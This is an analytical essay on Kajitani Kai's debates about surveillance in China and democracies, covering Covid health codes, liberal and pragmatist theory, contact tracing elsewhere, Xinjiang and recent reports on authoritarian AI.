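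These workers got by largely on their own. Factories and IT companies temporarily took on staff from closed restaurants and hotels, an arrangement called "employee sharing". Others delivered food or sold goods from street stalls, which Premier Li Keqiang praised on a visit to Yantai. Kajitani argues that the crisis was hard to see because workers moved so easily between insecure jobs. His evidence shows that migrants bore much more of the burden than others did, and that calling everyone from the head of an internet company to a laid-off waiter "the people" hides this. It doesn't show that the campaign against the virus left migrants worse off overall, since they also benefited from the low number of deaths.

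Kajitani takes a longer history of the term "the people" from the sociologist Sakai Takashi and the Italian thinker Mario Tronti. They trace it to the crowd that followed Moses out of slavery, rather than to citizens debating in a square. In 1848 it became obvious that a people could be sovereign in theory while others exploited them in practice. On this view, anger at comfortable talk of citizenship comes from a real grievance. Kajitani tentatively suggests that Beijing was covering over the same grievance when it turned against the internet companies under the slogan of "common prosperity". Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan for the cause by 2025. Some of that money may have reached poor workers, but they had no say in the amount or its purpose.

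### Xu Jilin's universal liberalism

The Shanghai historian Xu Jilin defends the citizen's side with arguments from Kant and John Rawls, who held that principles of justice apply to everyone. In *Rethinking China's Rise* he criticises Chinese statism since 2000 and historicist thinkers who set "Chinese values" against universal civilisation. But he also wants to develop universal principles from Chinese tradition. *Tianxia*, "all under heaven", was the old idea of a civilised order with China's central plains at its core. In *The New Tianxia*, Xu (2018) proposes a universal order without a central country or region. States would remain equally sovereign but would no longer put national interest above everything else. The translation site Reading the China Dream describes this as a liberal's attempt to reclaim tradition from the New Confucians, who insist that Chinese civilisation is unique.

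When a collection of Xu's essays came out in Japanese in 2020, Koyasu Nobukuni found it not universal enough, because he doubted that any version of *tianxia* could avoid retelling the story of empire. Iwata Masayuki, by contrast, found Xu's universalism too Anglo-American. He objected that Britain and America could stay loyal to "universal civilisation" because of advantages they had while they industrialised, which latecomers such as Germany and Japan lacked. He thought Xu had ignored this entirely. Chu (2020), in *Whither Chinese IR*, chose Xu's theory as a test case because Xu explicitly tries to avoid putting China at the centre, and found internal tensions there too.

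Kajitani mostly sides with Iwata. He argues that liberals like Xu leave the economy out of what they call universal, and so have little to say about the inequality that comes with capitalist growth. This would explain why they struggle against a government that offers safety and rising incomes. For example, a migrant who has lost her job may agree that she has a right to free speech but still need help paying her rent.

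The criticism seems to describe Xu's position in China fairly, but liberalism need not have this gap. Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off, and a liberal who took this seriously could have criticised Beijing's Covid spending as sharply as Kajitani does.

### Trial, error and experience

Kajitani found the positive value he was looking for in Uno's book *民主主義のつくり方* ("How to make democracy"), which draws on American pragmatism. Uno takes pragmatism to mean that nobody knows the right answer in advance, so small groups should try things out on their own responsibility. Society then looks at the results, and others copy what worked. This differs from everyday Japanese, where "pragmatic" suggests someone who compromises for lack of conviction. Uno's example is Ama, a town in the remote Oki islands that attracted young outsiders and used their ideas to revive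 itself. Ama had learned from the hot-spring resort of Yufuin, and other towns now want to copy Ama.

Kajitani feared that people would lose this kind of learning if they all followed an algorithm. Suppose route A takes 20 minutes and route B takes 25, so a traffic system sends every driver along A. If roadworks on B then end and it takes only 15 minutes, nobody may find out. The designers can fix this by testing B with a few cars, as internet companies constantly test their pages, but then only the designers learn anything.

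Kajitani would rather defend experience than "human rights", which he thinks is too abstract an idea to move people in Japan. In March 2020 Gallup International asked people in 30 countries whether they would sacrifice some of their human rights to stop the virus spreading. On average 75% said they would. In Italy 93% did, but in Japan only 32%, the lowest share of any country. Kajitani doubts that the Japanese care more about rights, since hardly anyone complained of losing them when shops closed and travel stopped. He suspects that they said no because they pictured a censored society like China. He thinks the Japanese are wary of giving the state their data because of memories of the war, which are fading. He also feels, without offering evidence, that in Taiwan and South Korea the memory of winning democracy from military rulers helps citizens stop the government abusing its Covid data.

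Experiments can also lead to deaths. By the time of the conversation more than 130,000 Americans had died of Covid, and Kajitani thought that even liberal-minded Chinese overwhelmingly preferred their own government's approach. Uno replied that a society with many experiments under way can turn to another when one fails, and asked how China would change course if Xi's system stopped working. Uno's argument is stronger for slow problems, such as an ageing town, than for an epidemic, where a failed experiment in one district lets the disease spread to the next.

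Kajitani points out that China already experiments a great deal. Small companies in Shenzhen try an idea, fail and try another, and local economic policies that work spread across the country. The health code spread the same way, from Hangzhou to other cities. So local experiment limits surveillance only if the people living under it can also judge it. Kajitani sees little chance of this while Xi is in power, because on matters such as epidemics or Hong Kong the whole society takes the same position.

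### Where wants come from

In his April 2021 essay, Kajitani turned to Hegel's idea of recognition, which he takes from *現代経済学のヘーゲル的転回* ("The Hegelian turn in modern economics"), the Japanese edition of a book by the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath and the philosopher Ivan Boldyrev. They argue that rewards and penalties, which mainstream economists use to explain why people obey rules, work only because people already recognise them as part of a valid institution. For example, a parking fine and a mugger's demand may cost a driver the same amount, but she regards only the fine as a rule.

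They make a similar point about wants, arguing that even desires that look natural are shaped by institutions, which in turn rest on people's recognition of one another. This is a problem for utilitarians, who start from what people want. Suppose that cameras would give each of a district's 10,000 residents 0.8 units of well-being in extra safety, but that each would lose 1 unit from being filmed because they have never lived with cameras. The total is a loss of 2,000 units, so the planner should not install them. If a planner installs them anyway, then ten years later the residents are used to being filmed and lose only 0.3 units each, so the cameras now produce a net gain of 5,000 units. The calculation favours whichever arrangement already exists, so a government can change the result by changing the arrangement.

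Some utilitarians respond to this difficulty by arguing that only the wants people would have if they were well informed should count. But critics of nudging point out that records of behaviour don't reveal those wants. Recognition theory gives a reason to ask how people came to want what they want, and whether they could have refused the institution that shaped them, though it doesn't offer a better way to add up wants.

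Kajitani's own use of the theory is less convincing. He claims that China's Covid controls rested on mutual recognition and were not simply the work of a dictatorship. His evidence is that hardly anyone in the West or Japan called for the same measures, however effective they were. That may show that people elsewhere did not recognise such controls as valid, but it doesn't show that people in China did, because they may have complied out of fear rather than conviction.

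### Acting under censorship

Neither theory offers much practical advice to a citizen whose government censors her. Uno's method depends on people sharing their results, which censors can prevent, though not always. The liberal scholar Rong Jian published an attack on Wang Hui's essay in May 2020, and in a second piece compared Wang Hui's attitude to the regime with Heidegger's to the Nazis. Censors removed the first piece almost at once. According to Ownby's introduction to Wang Hui's essay, Rong altered the text slightly and reposted it at other addresses, and hundreds of thousands of people eventually read it. This was a kind of trial and error that helped intellectuals continue an argument, but it gave readers no control over policy.

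Recognition theory implies that citizens have some power, since an institution weakens when enough of them stop accepting it, but it is difficult for them to act together. If each of 1,000 residents would refuse to scan a code provided that 100 others also refused, all of them may keep scanning because none can find out what the others think. Censorship hides their views from one another, and they have few other ways to learn them because intermediate bodies are weak.

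In late November 2022, people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities got round censorship for a few days. A fire in an apartment block in Urumqi had killed ten people, and many believed Covid barriers had hindered their escape. Crowds gathered holding blank sheets of paper. People understood what the sheets meant, though there was nothing on them to censor. The government abandoned most of its Covid controls within two weeks. But the virus was already spreading faster than officials could contain it, and the policy had become very costly, so nobody can say how much the protests contributed. The police then used phone location data and cameras to track down some of the protesters.

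## Whether liberal democracies face the same problem

Kajitani argues in his 2019 paper that no clear line divides Chinese from Western acceptance of surveillance, and that citizens in Xi's China have little hope of checking the government. Both claims can be true, because people who accept surveillance for the same reasons may have different safeguards against its abuse, such as the ability to take the government to court.

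The motive for surveillance also exists in democracies. A New Yorker writing in the American magazine Commonweal describes how a double-parked car in Queens traps a school bus or a delivery van while its driver leans on the horn. The writer points out that cameras in Hangzhou would flag the car immediately. Tabata reports that the Canadian sociologist David Lyon, the best-known scholar of surveillance, now considers "state surveillance" a dated phrase because ordinary people eagerly take part in surveillance through social media.

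Safeguards are harder to compare, since having them doesn't mean they work. In 2002 Japan began linking its municipal registers of residents in a national network. Opponents called this unconstitutional and, according to Tabata, sued the state in 35 places. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2008. But only about 5% of the population ever got the card that went with the network, and the government later replaced that card with another. Public indifference seems to have limited the system more than the lawsuits did.

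Scholars disagree about how much independent activity survives in China. The *Made in China Journal* article *Will There Be a Civil Society in the Xi Jinping Era?* cites some who describe the harshest crackdown since 1989 and others who stress that voluntary groups have always had to negotiate with the state. Even on the more hopeful view, a group that has to negotiate for room to operate is in a weak position to sue the state over a national database.

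### Contact tracing outside China

Kajitani's most direct evidence for a shared problem is contact tracing. He told Uno in 2020 that South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia had also introduced technology to find people who had been near someone infected, and that Japan had launched an app in June. Governments promised to use it only against Covid and to take care with personal data, but he thought the whole world was adopting the phone-based surveillance that China had pioneered. Uno saw a difference between regions, with much of Europe shutting down whole cities while East Asia tracked individuals in fine detail. On this point, he thought South Korea had more in common with China than with Italy.

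The systems differed a good deal, though. Japan's app, COCOA, used Bluetooth to store random codes from other phones that had been close by for 15 minutes or more. If a user tested positive and chose to report it, those phones showed an alert. The app didn't collect anyone's location, the government never learned who had met whom, and nobody had to install it. But it worked badly, and a fault stopped alerts from reaching many Android users for about four months before officials noticed.

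South Korea's system was much closer to China's. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, the country changed the law to let health officials obtain phone location and card payment records without a warrant. Officials also published the routes of infected people. When Covid-19 spread through Seoul nightclubs, including some gay clubs, in May 2020, many visitors feared that tracing would expose them, and the city offered anonymous tests. Kajitani points out that the democratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan inherited their systems for keeping track of residents from authoritarian governments, which had built them during long years of civil war or martial law.

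Some promises about Covid data did not last. Singapore's government had said it would use tracing data only against the virus, but in January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. Parliament then passed a law restricting this to seven kinds of serious crime. In Western Australia the police used check-in records from the state's Covid app in a murder investigation and refused to stop, so the state parliament banned the practice in June 2021. Officials in both places used data that people had given for health reasons for another purpose, as officials in Zhengzhou did with the red codes. Unlike in Zhengzhou, elected bodies then debated the new use in public, though Singapore's parliament, which one party has always dominated, made most of it legal.

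Canada's freezing of protesters' bank accounts is a closer parallel to the red codes. In February 2022 the government declared an emergency to end protests by truck drivers and others who had blocked central Ottawa over Covid rules. Banks froze more than 200 accounts without a court order. The government lifted the emergency after nine days, and the law then required it to hold a public inquiry, which concluded that the declaration had been justified. A federal judge ruled in January 2024 that it had not been. Unlike the Henan depositors, the account holders saw the legality of the government's actions debated openly, but only long after the freeze had served its purpose.

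### Polls and culture

The Gallup International poll on giving up rights suggests that people in democracies are quite willing to trade freedom for safety, although far more people agreed in Italy than in Japan. The poll ran from 9 to 22 March 2020. Italy entered a national lockdown as polling began, whereas Japan did not declare an emergency until April, so part of the gap may reflect how frightened people in each country were at the time.

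Kajitani suspects that the Japanese were thinking of censorship, and believes that Westerners were thinking of freedom of movement. Uno agreed, and added that Europeans shared a sense of how much they were giving up and saw the limit as something to argue over. If this is right, people in different countries were answering different questions, which also makes the poll harder to use. Someone who accepted a six-week curfew had not agreed to let the police keep her location records. The poll is therefore poor evidence about surveillance, though it is decent evidence of a common willingness to make sacrifices in an emergency.

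By November 2021 Kajitani was putting more weight on the differences between China and the democracies. He was responding to the economist Narita Yusuke, who had argued that democracies suffered more Covid deaths per million people and larger economic losses, and that democracy had met one defeat after another this century. Two political scientists, Higashijima Masaaki and Annaka Susumu, replied that authoritarian governments have reason to hide deaths. When researchers account for the transparency of each country's data, the link between democracy and deaths is no longer statistically significant.

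Kajitani thought the reply was fair but inconclusive. Transparent countries are mostly democracies, so it is hard to tell from the statistics whether autocracies are hiding deaths or democracies are failing to prevent them. He also used the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's distinction between natural dangers and those that people create, such as an overbearing state. Hardly anyone doubts that democracy is good at reducing the second kind, but that doesn't make it good at stopping a new virus. The distinction explains how people could admire China's results in 2020 without having reason to want its kind of policing.

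He then turned to "culture" and the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. About 80% of Chinese respondents trusted their government a great deal or quite a lot, far more than in other major countries. Elsewhere the share reached 50% mainly in places such as Taiwan and South Korea. The survey's best-known map has two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. The societies labelled Confucian on the map are secular but put more weight on survival than Western ones do, and Japan falls in between.

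This fits awkwardly with the 2019 claim. If the Chinese accept surveillance because their culture ranks survival above self-expression, then China and the West do differ, even if the line between them is blurred. Kajitani partly avoids the contradiction by changing which problem they share. In the 2021 essay, the worldwide problem is that states exploit "the people" in whose name they rule, and he sees the populism of Donald Trump's supporters as one symptom. That may be true, but it concerns capitalism more than surveillance.

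The map also contains a counterexample, which Kajitani notices. Taiwan and China are at almost the same point on the scale from survival to self-expression, yet Taiwan has free elections and independent courts, so a country's position on the scale doesn't determine whether its citizens can check their government. Trust also means something different where voters can remove a government they have stopped trusting and have less reason to hide their views from an interviewer. If institutions shape what people want, as the recognition theorists argue, the values in the survey may partly result from the regime.

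Kajitani cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's warning that standard measures of culture carry the biases of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. He applies it to indices of democracy and transparency. The warning seems to apply equally to a map whose main scale runs towards self-expression.

### Gray's convergence thesis

The British philosopher John Gray, in *Surveillance Capitalism Vs. The Surveillance State*, goes further than Kajitani and proposes a common cause for surveillance in China and the West. He argues that neighbours and workmates in old industrial towns used to keep order by watching one another. Globalisation and frequent job changes broke up these communities in the West, while war, Mao's campaigns and mass migration did the same in China. Both societies became lonely and disorderly, and cameras replaced the watching that neighbours had done.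 Gray finds Bentham's influence on both sides. Chinese officials often cite "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", and Gray thinks that nudging sets no clear limit to government and could turn into a "soft totalitarianism".

Cameras don't seem to have replaced watching by neighbours in China, which has plenty of both, as the residents' committees at the gates showed during Covid. The political scientist Minxin Pei attributes the Communist Party's hold on power mainly to its ability to spy on citizens. But according to The Signal's *The Sentinel State* (2024), a notice of his book of that name, he gives more weight to the party's own organisation and its huge network of informants than to facial recognition cameras. A democracy can buy the same cameras, but it has no ruling party with a branch in almost every workplace and university.

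Gray also compares China's social credit system with companies such as Airbnb, which can ban a user for life without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. He thinks the effects are not radically different. But a banned guest can still book a hotel, whereas a person on a Chinese court's blacklist of debtors can't buy a plane ticket from any airline. The comparison would be much stronger if companies shared their bans. Gray calls the Chinese project totalitarian, partly because it punishes people who have no prospect of a legal remedy, so he accepts that the safeguards differ. His thesis is about why societies want surveillance.

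Rory Schacter gives Kajitani some support on this question in *The Emerging Democratic Surveillance State*. Schacter starts from Montesquieu, who defined political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from believing oneself safe. If digital surveillance makes people in divided democracies feel safer, they will probably want more of it, and defenders of privacy have to reckon with that. But Montesquieu's definition comes from his chapter on the separation of powers, where he argues that nobody is safe if the same people make the laws, carry them out and judge offenders. A camera may make a resident feel safe from burglars, but the resident may still have good reason to fear the officials who control it.

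### Suzuki, Sen and Xinjiang

Suzuki's charge that the book endorses a dictatorship's surveillance is also an objection to the idea that China and the West share a problem. If they do, it makes sense for them to discuss it as equals. By Kajitani's account, Suzuki thought nobody could emphasise this and still criticise China's injustices. Kajitani replied that the two are compatible, and that societies can't develop universal norms unless they first recognise one another. He wants norms that keep changing as societies deal with each other and reflect on their own conduct, instead of a fixed standard that one side brings to the discussion.

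His reply draws on Sen's *The Idea of Justice*. It wrongly assumes that anyone who judges societies against an ideal, as Sen thinks Kant and Rawls did, will refuse to recognise a state that falls short of it. Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that liberal societies should treat some undemocratic societies as equals if they respect basic human rights and consult their people. Suzuki could have held China to an ideal and still favoured talking to it.

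Sen's method is also less favourable to China than Kajitani's use of it suggests, because injustices in Xinjiang grew far worse from 2017. The police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined checkpoint, phone and other records and flagged people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. According to leaked official documents, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

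Kajitani and Takaguchi's book condemned the camps as inhumane, so it is unfair to say that it simply excuses Beijing. But the condemnation does not resolve the serious problem that Xinjiang poses for its thesis of a happy surveillance state. Surveillance brought Uyghurs far more policing than convenience, and the contentment of most people elsewhere did not protect them. A utilitarian could still object to the camps because of the immense suffering they caused, but only if the calculation counted people whom the state prevented from describing that suffering.

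Recognition between societies can also leave out the people in the camps. A Japanese minister who meets a Chinese one is dealing with the government that runs the camps, and the inmates have no say. Sen wants open public discussion, including voices from abroad, to expose injustices. That supports Kajitani's case for dialogue with China, but it also means listening to exiled Uyghurs whom Beijing would like to exclude.

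Some writers on Xinjiang share Kajitani's suspicion of a simple contrast between democratic and authoritarian regimes. One endorsement of the essay collection *Xinjiang Year Zero* calls "democracy vs totalitarianism" an obsolete distinction and praises the contributors for connecting the region to global capitalism, racism and surveillance technology. Those connections help explain how the state acquired its tools, but are less useful for explaining why Uyghurs could not get a judge to release them.

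### AI surveillance in 2025 and 2026

Newer AI systems may extend this kind of control to languages the authorities used to find difficult. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinese government is developing tools to monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has begun testing some. Companies have little reason to build good models for such small markets, so the state pays. Ryan and colleagues also describe pressure on courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences, which could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. They chose the areas where political control was growing fastest, so their report is a better guide to the worst uses of AI than to everyday life.

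The tools may also be less capable than they sound. A Chinese law in force since July 2026 requires schools to teach mainly in Mandarin and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, report that the AI models they tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian, and conclude that AI can't yet police minority languages as thoroughly as the law demands. Their test is indirect, since a public chatbot may comply with a request that a police system would detect.

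Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, identify a trade-off between missing dissidents and flagging innocent people that better software won't remove. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are planning a protest. A system that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 10,000 innocent people. If officials tighten the test so that it wrongly flags only 0.1%, that number falls to about 1,000, but the system may then catch only 50 of the organisers. They argue that autocrats swing between these errors, targeting too many people until the public rebels and then suddenly easing off.

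Their main example is the end of zero-Covid after the blank-paper protests. The example is imperfect because the lockdowns that angered people confined whole districts without predicting who was dangerous. The protests are better evidence of why people accept restrictions. Many who had welcomed the controls in 2020 turned against them when the burden grew, as one would expect if they had accepted them out of self-interest, and plenty of people in democracies did the same. In Xinjiang, however, officials flagged innocent people in huge numbers for years and no backlash forced them to stop. Wrongly flagging people seems to restrain a government only if those people, or others who sympathise with them, can make trouble for it.

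Democracies make the same errors when they use such systems. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that predictive policing and automated welfare checks have led to racial profiling and wrongful debts, but they hold that the crucial difference is intent, because democracies cause harm through neglect while China does so deliberately. Australia's "robodebt" scheme fits their view of democracies fairly well. From 2015 it relied on crude income averaging to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The government conceded in court in 2019 that the method was unlawful, and a royal commission later found that officials had ignored warnings.

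Intent is less useful for judging the surveillance that Edward Snowden disclosed. The United States had deliberately collected its citizens' phone records in bulk, with the approval of a secret court. Congress ended that programme in 2015, but only because Snowden had broken the law to reveal it. The American case was different because newspapers could publish the documents and legislators could act on them. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), published on the institute's website, *The Strategist*, argues that "AI safety" should cover abuse by governments, and there is no good reason to apply that only to authoritarian ones.

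Recent work on "digital authoritarianism" has moved in this direction. *第11回 デジタル権威主義とは何か* ("What is digital authoritarianism?", 2026), an article in the Japanese web magazine webあかし, adopts a definition by Tony Roberts and Marjoke Oosterom, who screened 4,840 papers and analysed the 32 most relevant. Under this definition, an actor uses digital technology for a repressive act, such as surveillance or spreading disinformation. The act has an immediate effect, such as silencing critics, and is meant to help the actor gain or keep political power. The actor can be a democratic government or a company. The definition would cover an elected government that uses spyware on opposition politicians to stay in office, but not a city that uses cameras to catch double-parked cars. It suits Kajitani's argument because it classifies acts rather than countries, but it leaves out whether victims can do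 anything about the repression.

Democracies can also weaken their own safeguards. Ryan and colleagues describe how President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced AI to report safety tests and treated discrimination and loss of privacy as dangers. In 2025 the second Trump administration revoked the order, dropped the civil-rights protections and let agencies waive risk controls. This could have happened without any change in Americans' reasons for accepting surveillance.
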